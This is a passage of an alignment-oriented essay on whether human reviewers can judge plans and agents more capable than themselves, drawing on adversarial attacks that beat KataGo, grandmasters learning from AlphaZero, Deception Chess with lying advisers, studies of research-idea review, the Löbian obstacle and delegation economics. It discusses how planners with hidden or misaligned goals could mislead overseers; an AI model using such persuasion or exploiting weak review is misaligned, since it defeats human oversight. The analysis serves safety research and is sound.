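Even when a novice knows that one player is far stronger than another, predicting that the stronger player will win can fail almost every time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, then the leading Go program. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

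The opponents won by leading KataGo into serious blunders that it would not make against an ordinary player, although they did not play Go well themselves. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts also learned to use it, and beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

Elo ratings cannot represent this result. They give each player a single number, so if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be rated above C. But KataGo could beat the best human players, they would presumably have beaten the specially trained opponents, and those opponents beat KataGo. KataGo's rating summarised its games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, and it was a poor guide to games against the specially trained ones.

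Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, training through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changing the design of the neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent, and most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. The researchers had regarded Go as a favourable setting for defence because the programs are so strong on average and the game is narrow.

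A town council should ask whether anything will search for the weak points in its flood scheme. An engineering firm's record in ordinary conditions is good evidence about how its next flood wall will perform, because a river does not search for weak points. The record is weaker evidence about whether the software controlling the sluice gates will withstand a hacker.

The Go results also show that a weaker party can sometimes beat a much stronger one. But the attackers could train their programs against KataGo, and people who faced a more capable adversary only once would have no such practice.

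### Teaching grandmasters to see AlphaZero's ideas

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example leaves open how much an explanation can help a reviewer who doesn't recognise a good plan on sight. Schut and colleagues tested something close to this with four chess grandmasters. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Their teacher was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

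Schut and colleagues first had to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for patterns in its neural network that distinguished the preferred line from the others. They treated each pattern as a candidate "concept" and kept it only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because they fit AlphaZero's games no better than human games.

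The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
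| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% afterwards. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn push. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why provoking the pawn helped.

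This is good evidence that experts can appreciate some plans after an explanation even though they would not have chosen them. The evidence that the grandmasters learned the specific concepts is weaker. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it involved only four people. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the concepts to weaker versions of AlphaZero, they checked for general learning by training some versions on random positions instead. They had no such comparison group for the grandmasters.

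The teaching did not always work. In the last phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then picked a different one. In an example from the 2023 version, one of them rejected a pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero had calculated that reply and evaluated the rook as badly placed. The grandmaster had thought of the right move but misjudged it.

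The study can't show how well the grandmasters would have handled bad advice, because AlphaZero actually preferred every line they studied. Someone who praises ten good plans after hearing the reasons for them might also praise a bad plan that came with equally persuasive reasons.

### Advisers who may be lying

Some users of LessWrong tried an informal version of that harder test. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a weak player called Alex faced Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. Three stronger players advised Alex. Zane was honest, while the other two wanted Alex to lose. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private.

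If Alex had followed the majority of the advisers, the two liars could have outvoted Zane whenever they agreed on a bad move. If Alex had picked an adviser at random each time, he would have had a (1/3)⁵ chance, or about 0.4%, of following Zane at five decisive moments in a row. To do better, Alex had to judge the advisers' arguments or work out who was lying.

An adviser who recommends an obvious blunder loses all influence, so the liars had to give sound advice most of the time and save the bad advice for a moment when Alex could not see through it. This strategy is similar to cheating by consulting an engine only at the critical moves.

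Readers disagreed about what such games could show. One thought that once the gap in ability is too large, the weaker player can only fall back on general principles, but both sides can quote principles for their move, and the details of the position decide who is right. The same reader noted that most computer opponents don't set traps, so the liars have to talk the player into a mistake rather than just keep quiet about a danger. That makes the game easier for the honest adviser than it might be against a cunning human opponent. In a later game, advisers had to spend part of the opening explaining chess notation to the player.

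A few games between volunteers can't establish how often honest advice prevails, but *Deception Chess* does separate ability from goals. All three advisers understood chess better than Alex did, and Alex most needed to know which of them wanted Alex to win.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

A chess engine can settle arguments about a move, but no comparable tool exists for research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out research ideas to test whether experts can judge them on paper.

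The ideas, all for new ways of prompting language models, came from an earlier study in which expert reviewers had rated proposals by human researchers and by an AI system. In the new study, 43 researchers each received one idea at random. People had written 19 of these ideas and the AI system 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Both sets of reviewers used scales from 1 to 10.

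| Source of ideas | Measure | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Human researchers | Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI system | Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| AI system | Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried them, the AI system's ideas had scored significantly higher than the human ones. They lost this lead after people tried them. The human ideas then had the higher average score, although with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance.

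The comparison between people and AI is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than those of late 2026. The results about the reviewers matter more here. They suggest that the reviewers were not good at telling in advance which ideas would succeed. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI system's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For excitement about the AI system's ideas, it was −0.32.

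With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. The reviewers before and after were different people, so ordinary disagreement between them would also have pulled the correlations towards zero. The study gives no sign that the first reviewers could rank the ideas, but it doesn't rule out that they had some skill.

Si and colleagues also read the reviewers' comments to see what had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that a good score depended entirely on it. After the experiments, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measurements and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

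Some proposals had impressed reviewers with planned work that was never carried out. One AI idea involved asking native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this change. In all, researchers replaced human studies with automatic evaluation in six of the AI system's ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the main results. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist.

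Spotting these problems did not require superhuman knowledge, since anyone could have searched for the dataset or estimated the cost of hiring native speakers. The reviewers were experts in the field, and the planner was no smarter than they were. So reviewers can misjudge a plan even without the gap in ability that Vinge's Principle is about.

The findings support Wentworth's view that knowing what to check is the hard part. They also fit Christiano's view, since the second group of reviewers found the faults in an average of under an hour each once they had results to look at. The findings don't support confidence in reviewers' judgements based on the proposal alone.

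### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The answer matters to anyone who plans to hand such research over to AI systems, or to use one system to review another's plans. Carrying out all the proposals was impractical, so the study used the opinions of experienced human researchers as the standard.

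Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored several proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, the researchers agreed only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements in which the researchers were highly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

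The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. On these relatively clear cases, researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60%, or about 55 pairs, where guessing would give 46 on average. According to the full paper by Baig and colleagues, Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and no other model could be distinguished from chance. The others included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

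With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web.

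A more basic limitation is that the test measures whether a model agrees with experts, not whether the proposals would succeed. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts' opinions before the experiments had little visible connection with how the ideas turned out. If the same is true of safety research, finding out whether a model is right requires running the experiments, even when it agrees with the researchers.

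AI models look much better when they can see experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes eight open-ended AI research problems on which a model designs an experiment, receives the results and then designs the next one. A separate program writes all the code, so the test measures only how well the model chooses and interprets experiments. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

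*TASTE* and *TasteVal* tested different models on different tasks, so we can't attribute the contrast to feedback alone. Still, it suggests that an agent can be good at improving a plan when it sees results after each step without being good at choosing the right plan in advance. A reviewer who can break a large plan into small trials may not need to be good at judging the whole plan on paper.

### From games and research ideas to plans for the world

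In chess and Go, everyone agrees on what counts as success and can see the whole position, yet AlphaGo still surprised professionals with legal moves. Yudkowsky considered Go much less rich than the real world, where he expected a superhuman planner to produce greater surprises. If he is right, experiments with board games understate how far a real-world plan could go beyond what its reviewer understands.

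These experiments may also make the reviewer's task look harder than it is. The professionals who watched AlphaGo saw its moves but heard no reasons for them. A council can ask its engineers why the bank should be lower, commission a second opinion, or test one pump before buying twenty. The grandmasters had a little help of this kind, and it seems to have benefited them somewhat.

Research proposals are closer to a council's papers, because both are written plans with no agreed formula for success, and reviewers have to imagine what might go wrong. A council could easily overlook running costs or approve a scheme for an attractive feature that the budget will not cover, much as the first reviewers did in the study by Si and colleagues. But a failed prompting experiment only wastes about a hundred hours, so reviewers of a dam have stronger reasons to look for faults and would usually take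 much longer. None of these studies measured how much the extra time and care would improve their judgement.

The experiments also provide little evidence about planners with the wrong goals. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo were all built to win, and observers knew it. Only the Deception Chess games included experts who wanted the person they advised to fail, and those games were the least systematic of the experiments. A stronger test would be to show grandmasters a mix of AlphaZero's real plans and bad plans that another engine had chosen to look convincing, each with a persuasive explanation, and ask them to tell the two apart.

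## Formal models of approving an agent without knowing what it will do

Sometimes a reviewer has to approve an agent instead of a plan. A council that appoints an engineer for ten years accepts decisions the engineer has not yet thought about, so it has no proposal to inspect.

Researchers in three fields have worked out exact conditions under which it is reasonable to approve an agent without knowing what it will do. Logicians working on AI asked when a machine should approve its own replacement. Philosophers asked when a person should let an expert decide, and economists asked when a superior should hand a decision to a subordinate.

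### A machine that approves its successor

A program that can rewrite itself has to judge the new version before running it. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that existing methods might prove that a drone obeys its rules of engagement. They expect an AI general running a whole war to be much harder to check, because it could invent strategies nobody had considered.

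The copying argument implies that a program can't work out everything a more capable successor would do, so it has to reason about the successor in more general terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as trusting that your future self is using its intelligence to pursue your goals, even though you can't predict exactly what it will do.

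Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives a rule for such reasoning: mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". Compare two claims about a program that manages flood defences:

- The successor will raise the wall by 40 centimetres, and this will keep the town dry.
- For every action the successor takes, it will first have proved that the action keeps the town dry.

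Making the first claim requires being able to predict the successor's choice, but anyone who can read the successor's program can check the second by seeing whether the program contains that rule.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used this rule in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor with the same essential properties, which can then do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

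*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this type. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component called the suggester may propose another action, but it must supply a formal proof that the action's expected value is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid. This removes the need to trust the suggester, much as checking a proof in Lean removes the need to trust its author.

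### Löb's theorem

The difficulty starts when the proposed action is to install a successor. Let T be the formal system in which the agent checks proofs, and suppose that the successor will use T as well. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. Reading the successor's program shows that it will either take its own default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
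3. So the successor will always do at least as well as its default.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as mine, so installing the successor is at least as good as my default.

The agent can establish the first step by inspecting the code, and Fallenstein and Soares assume it can also show that the new default is no worse. But the agent needs a proof in T of every step, and T can't prove the second one, even though anyone who relies on T already believes that what T proves is true.

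The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. For any formal system T that includes basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem says:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

In other words, T can prove "if I can prove this, then it is true" only about statements that it can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then the larger system formed by adding "not φ" to T can prove that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction, so the larger system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction, T already proves φ.

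The agent doesn't know which action the successor will take, so it needs the second step for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T could supply this only if it already proved that every possible action, including the most destructive one, is at least as good as the successor's default. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the default would have to be the worst of all possible policies. A sensible T doesn't prove this, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

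This problem arises only when an agent has to approve actions it can't foresee. If it could predict its successor's exact action, it could check that action directly.

The difficulty extends beyond systems for checking proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent once they include sentences about themselves. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

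### Why an agent shouldn't simply trust itself

One could try to solve the problem by giving the agent the missing step as an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to show that this can lead to terrible decisions.

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. But it reasons the same way at every later moment, so it never presses the button.

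Each version of the agent trusts the next one to press the button, so no version presses it. An agent that used ordinary set theory and could not trust its successor could not justify waiting, so it would press the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents this mistake as well as many harmless rewrites.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem disappears if the agent holds its belief in T outside T. An agent that acts on proofs must already believe, in some sense, that proofs lead to true conclusions, and it can extend this belief to other agents' proofs. This fairly describes how mathematicians treat each other's proofs. But the procrastinating agent also trusts its successor's proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal version of the paradox needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. Moving that trust outside the formal system doesn't explain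 why the agent would ever press the button.

### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed getting round the obstacle with a series of systems. T₀ is ordinary set theory, and each later system adds the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

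Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite series of systems in which each trusts the next, so an agent can keep approving rewrites forever. Every system in the series proves only true statements. Each trusts the next only on certain kinds of claim, such as "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t", where a computer could check the claim for any particular t.

*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, reports that two proposals avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but neither is satisfactory. Some of the remaining problems look simple. Suppose an agent that is short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the notebook a week later, it can conclude that it proved the theorem, but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from concluding that the theorem is true. Some designs can trust a slightly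 modified successor but not an exact copy, so the agent wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code.

In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that uses probability instead of proof, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made more progress in *Logical Induction* (2016). They described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves those probabilities as it computes for longer. They proved that this reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it supposes that its later probability for a statement will be above p, it then assigns the statement a probability of at least about p. It doesn't have to know what the later probability will be or how it will reach it.

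Logical induction gives an agent beliefs about mathematics, but the agent also needs a way to make decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study a decision theory in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They explain that logical induction does not support a suitable version of this theory. An earlier attempt to add the missing parts did not produce a result about tiling. A logical inductor's early beliefs can also be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for commitments.

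Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They prove that, under five assumptions, an agent that maximises expected value never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent knows it will later take the action with the highest expected value, but not which action that will be.

Another, much stronger assumption is that the agent expects its future choice to be at least as valuable as if it had identified the best action itself. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". A novice may expect a champion to win without being able to put an exact value on the champion's next move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption by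 letting the estimate be wrong by a small amount ε. Modifying itself can then seem better to the agent by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow in the rest of the argument. But if ε doesn't shrink, the agent may still prefer to modify itself.

Nobody has removed the Löbian obstacle completely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still discusses it alongside other formal limits on self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the goal of complete certification of a successor with approximate trust over a limited period.

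In all the proof-based models, the agent takes the successor's reasoning on trust, but it can read the successor's goal in its program. The obstacle therefore arises even between two agents with exactly the same goal. A council is in the opposite position with an engineer. It can judge how well the engineer reasons from past projects, but it has no program that shows what the engineer wants.

### Letting an expert decide

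Philosophers have studied the same kind of approval without using formal proofs. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, now called Reflection, about a person's trust in their own future opinions. If you suppose that tomorrow you will be 70% confident of rain on Sunday, then on that supposition you should be 70% confident of it now. Philosophers later applied the principle to experts. Write π for your probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be:

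π(q | P(q) = t) = t

Reflection describes deference without foresight, since you can accept it before you know what the expert thinks. But it is too strict. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can't hold for experts who may be modest, meaning not certain that they are the right person to defer to.

This example uses the numbers from one of their cases. A council thinks a river bank is equally likely to stand on clay or on gravel. Two surveyors disagree, with Anna 90% confident that it is clay and Ben 80% confident that it is gravel. The council and both surveyors agree that whoever is right about the ground is the real expert. The council doesn't yet know who holds which view.

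If the council learned that the expert was 90% confident of clay, it should be certain of clay, because the material the expert considers more likely is always the actual one. Reflection therefore fails, since it would have the council be only 90% confident. The council should still let the expert decide. If each had to bet on the material, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, the expert would always win, while the council would break even on average.

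New Reflection, a popular repair, tells you to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. This requirement is too weak. Suppose that whoever is the expert is always 80% confident of the wrong material. They would realise their mistake if they learned that they were the expert, so the council still counts as deferring to them under New Reflection. But they have not learned this and would lose every bet.

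Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let them decide. Their condition, which they call Value, holds if, for every possible set of options, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by picking any option yourself. You form this expectation before you know what the expert will choose.

They then look for a condition on your beliefs that is equivalent to Value, and call it Total Trust. For any quantity X, such as next year's flood damage or the profit from a new bridge, your estimate of X must satisfy

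E_you(X | expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

for every number t. If you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least 100, your own estimate should be at least 100. The condition applies to quantities as well as to the probabilities of single claims, and this matters. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which a person trusts an expert's probabilities for every claim, including conditional ones, but would still lose 0.26 on average by letting the expert choose between a certain bet and no bet.

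Their theorem states that **you totally trust an expert if and only if you would let the expert make every possible decision for you.**

The proof that Total Trust leads to Value is simple when there are only two options, A and B. Let X be the amount by which B is better than A. The expert chooses B only if they estimate X to be at least zero. By Total Trust, you should then also estimate X to be at least zero, so you don't expect to lose when they choose B over A. The proof for larger sets of options is harder.

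Conversely, if Total Trust fails, there is a decision you would not let the expert make. Suppose that on learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least 100, you would estimate X at only 90. Now consider a choice between X and a guaranteed 99. The expert will take X whenever they estimate it at 100 or more, and on those occasions you expect to get only 90, so you would rather take the 99 yourself than let the expert decide.

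Dorst and colleagues also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A reviewer can therefore look for greater accuracy in an expert's record, although no record can cover every quantity.

Most people trust experts only about certain subjects. You might rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw away old bananas. *Local Trust* describes Alice, who is overconfident when she gives a probability of 75%. If you must choose whether to delegate before hearing her opinion, you may still do better to let her decide, whatever the payoffs.

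For example, suppose a forecaster says 75% on some days, when it rains 70% of the time, and 80% on equally many others, when it rains 90% of the time. On all other days she correctly says 10%. A farmer wants to cover the crops whenever the chance of rain is at least 75%. If the forecaster decides, she covers them on all the 75% and 80% days, and it rains on 80% of those days overall. The farmer would do worse by always covering the crops or never covering them. Someone who could see each forecast would correct the 75% ones, but the farmer has to decide before seeing any of them.

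The theory builds your goals into the decision, so the expert doesn't need to share them. In Value, each option is scored by the utility it would bring you, and the expert picks the option with the highest expected score according to their own probabilities. Dorst and colleagues compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The theorem therefore concerns trust in the expert's beliefs, and assumes that the expert will use those beliefs on your behalf. A surveyor whose brother sells gravel might satisfy Total Trust and still recommend a scheme that needs a lot of gravel, to benefit his brother.

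### Paying for a difference in goals

Economists usually assume that the person making a proposal and the person approving it want different things. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority may approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate the real authority.

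In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each investigate a set of possible projects. Some of the projects are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. If the superior's investigation succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate's succeeds, he proposes his own favourite. With probability α, it is also her favourite and earns her B, and otherwise she gains nothing. If neither succeeds, they do nothing. When the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, her expected gain before the cost of her effort is

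E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.7, E is 0.3 and e is 0.6. The principal's expected gain is 30 + 29.4 = 59.4, and the subordinate has real authority 42% of the time.

She could instead give him the right to decide. He would then choose his own favourite whenever he was informed, and take her advice when only she was. With the same effort from both, her expected gain would fall to 42 + 12 = 54. But he has more reason to investigate if she can't overrule him. If e rises to 0.9, her expected gain is 63 + 3 = 66. In this example, she gains from delegating if it raises e above about 0.74.

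The superior in this model never regrets approving a proposal she can't judge, because the worst it can do is bring her nothing. Many real proposals can do harm. If a proposal costs her L when their interests differ, she should approve it only if

α × B > (1 − α) × L

If B is 100 and L is 900, α must be above 0.9. How close their interests need to be therefore depends on the potential damage.

### Handing over the decision

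*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, presents a model in which the loss from a difference in goals can be calculated exactly. Suppose a council needs to raise a river wall by between 0 and 1 metre, and thinks every amount in that range is equally likely to be right. An engineer knows the right amount, but always prefers to raise the wall b metres more than the council does. The council's loss is the square of the difference between the amount the wall is raised and the right amount.

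If the council decides without any information, it should raise the wall by half a metre. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which is the variance of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the engineer decides, the wall is always exactly b metres too high, so the loss is b². Handing over the decision is therefore better if

b² < 1/12, which means b < 1/√12, or about 0.29 metres

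In this case of Vingean uncertainty, the council knows how the engineer's goals differ from its own, so it can predict exactly how far the wall will be from the right height even though it can't predict what height the engineer will choose.

The council could also ask for the engineer's advice and make the decision itself. If the council believed everything the engineer said, the engineer would exaggerate by b. The council knows this, and Crawford and Sobel showed that the engineer can therefore communicate only roughly where the right height lies. When b is 0.1, for example, the most informative advice the engineer can credibly give is whether the right height is below or above 0.3 metres. The council then raises the wall by 0.15 or 0.65 metres, with an average loss of about 0.031. When b is 0.25 or more, no advice is credible, so the council does no better than if it had decided alone.

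In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared this kind of advice with full delegation. The table shows the council's average loss when the engineer gives the most informative advice possible.

| Bias b in metres | Council decides alone | Council decides after advice | Engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
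| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

Whenever the engineer's advice is worth anything, the council does better still by letting the engineer decide. If the advice can distinguish N ranges of height, the council's average loss is

1/(12N²) + b² × (N² − 1)/3

For N of 2 or more, the second term is already at least b², which is the whole cost of delegation.

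Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A subordinate who expects a veto will adjust the proposal to get it approved, so the proposal reveals less of what the subordinate knows. Reviewers often have a veto, but this result applies only to those who can't check the proposal themselves. A council that can calculate the right height from the engineer's data doesn't need to rely on the engineer's honesty.

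The 0.29-metre limit depends on how uncertain the council is about the right height. If the right height could be anywhere in a range of R metres, the limit is about 0.29 × R, so with a range of 5 metres the council could accept a bias of up to 1.44 metres. A reviewer who knows less has more to gain from delegating. This is reasonable if the planner's goals stay equally close to the reviewer's as the range grows, but when a planner has more options, its goals may also differ from the reviewer's in more ways.

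### Where goals enter the theories

The theories disagree less about ability than about what the reviewer already knows of the planner's goals.

| Theory | What the reviewer trusts | Goals | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection | The successor's reasoning | Written in the successor's program | The agent reads the program but not the future actions |
| Total Trust | The expert's beliefs | The expert uses the reviewer's goals | None |
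| Aghion and Tirole | The subordinate's information, and close enough interests | They agree with probability α | The superior can investigate for herself |
| Crawford and Sobel, Dessein | The subordinate's information, and a small enough bias | They differ by b | None, because the superior can't verify the advice |

Total Trust assumes that the reviewer and the expert have the same goals, and nearly the same goals are not enough, because Value covers every possible decision. If their goals differ at all, they disagree about some choice, and even a perfectly informed expert would then pick the option that is worse for the reviewer. Dessein's council can accept a slightly biased engineer because it delegates only the decision about the height of a wall. Delegating a particular decision therefore requires much less agreement about goals than approving an agent for all purposes.

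The economic models also assume that the superior knows α or b, and a reviewer often doesn't. The loss from full delegation is b², so an uncertain council should use the average of b², and a small chance of a large bias can dominate it. Suppose the council is 95% sure that the engineer's bias is 0.1 metres but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 2 metres. The average loss from delegating is

0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 2² = 0.21

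This is more than twice the loss from deciding alone, even though the engineer is probably close to ideal.

The council can reduce the risk by limiting the engineer's options, as Bengt Holmström studied in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). If the council allows any height up to 0.9 metres, an engineer with the small bias causes an average loss of about 0.009. An engineer with the large bias always builds to the limit, which causes an average loss of about 0.24. Weighted by the probability of each engineer, the average loss is about 0.02, a quarter of the loss when the council decides alone. The council still can't predict the height of the wall and doesn't know which engineer it has hired. But the limit works only because the council knows which heights are possible and can stop the engineer from exceeding 0.9 metres. In a rich domain, a reviewer may not know what to limit.

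## Does approving such a plan amount to trusting the planner's goals?

The council could limit the damage from a badly motivated engineer because it knew which wall heights were possible. Reviewers of an unfamiliar plan often have no such limit to rely on, and it is tempting to conclude that they can only trust the planner to want what they want. The argument for this conclusion has five steps:

1. The planner is more capable than the reviewer, and the plan will take effect in a rich domain.
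2. So the plan rests on facts or reasoning that the reviewer lacks.
3. So the reviewer can't settle what the plan will do by inspecting it.
4. What the reviewer knows about the planner can still support a forecast of the result.
5. So a reviewer who approves the plan is trusting the planner's goals.

The argument combines Yudkowsky's case in *AGI Ruin* against relying on checking with his explanation of why a passenger can expect to reach the airport. Vingean uncertainty alone is not enough to support the argument.

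Vinge's Principle implies that the reviewer could not have predicted the plan, but the reviewer may still understand it when shown it, as in the factoring example. Concluding that the plan rests on knowledge the reviewer lacks requires something like strong uncontainability, which is a separate claim about how much the planner knows.

Inspection may still be useful even if the plan does rest on such knowledge. The third step is true if "settle" means knowing all the effects for certain, but reviewers of ordinary plans don't have that certainty either. They need to know whether the plan is probably better than the alternatives, and an incomplete inspection can change that probability a lot.

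The fourth step relies on the second half of Vingean uncertainty, the confident forecast of the result. But a reviewer can make that forecast only by already knowing what the planner wants. So a reason to approve a plan has to come from evidence about the planner's goals and abilities, or from the plan, not from Vingean uncertainty itself.

The conclusion also assumes that once inspection falls short, only the planner's goals are left to rely on. There are other possibilities.

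### Three ways to be confident in a plan

The term "output evaluation" comes from Nate Soares. He asks people who work on AI alignment to imagine that they are about to launch an artificial general intelligence, and that they are at least 50% confident it will carry out some act that safely ends the period of greatest danger from AI. He then asks why they think they know this, and sorts the possible answers into three kinds.

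They may have read the system's plan and be so confident in it that the system's motives no longer matter, which is output evaluation. They may understand the system's thinking well enough to know that it never considered harming people, even if they can't say exactly what it will do, which Soares calls cognitive interpretability. Or they may have run the system on many similar tasks and corrected its faults along the way, which he calls heavy precedent.

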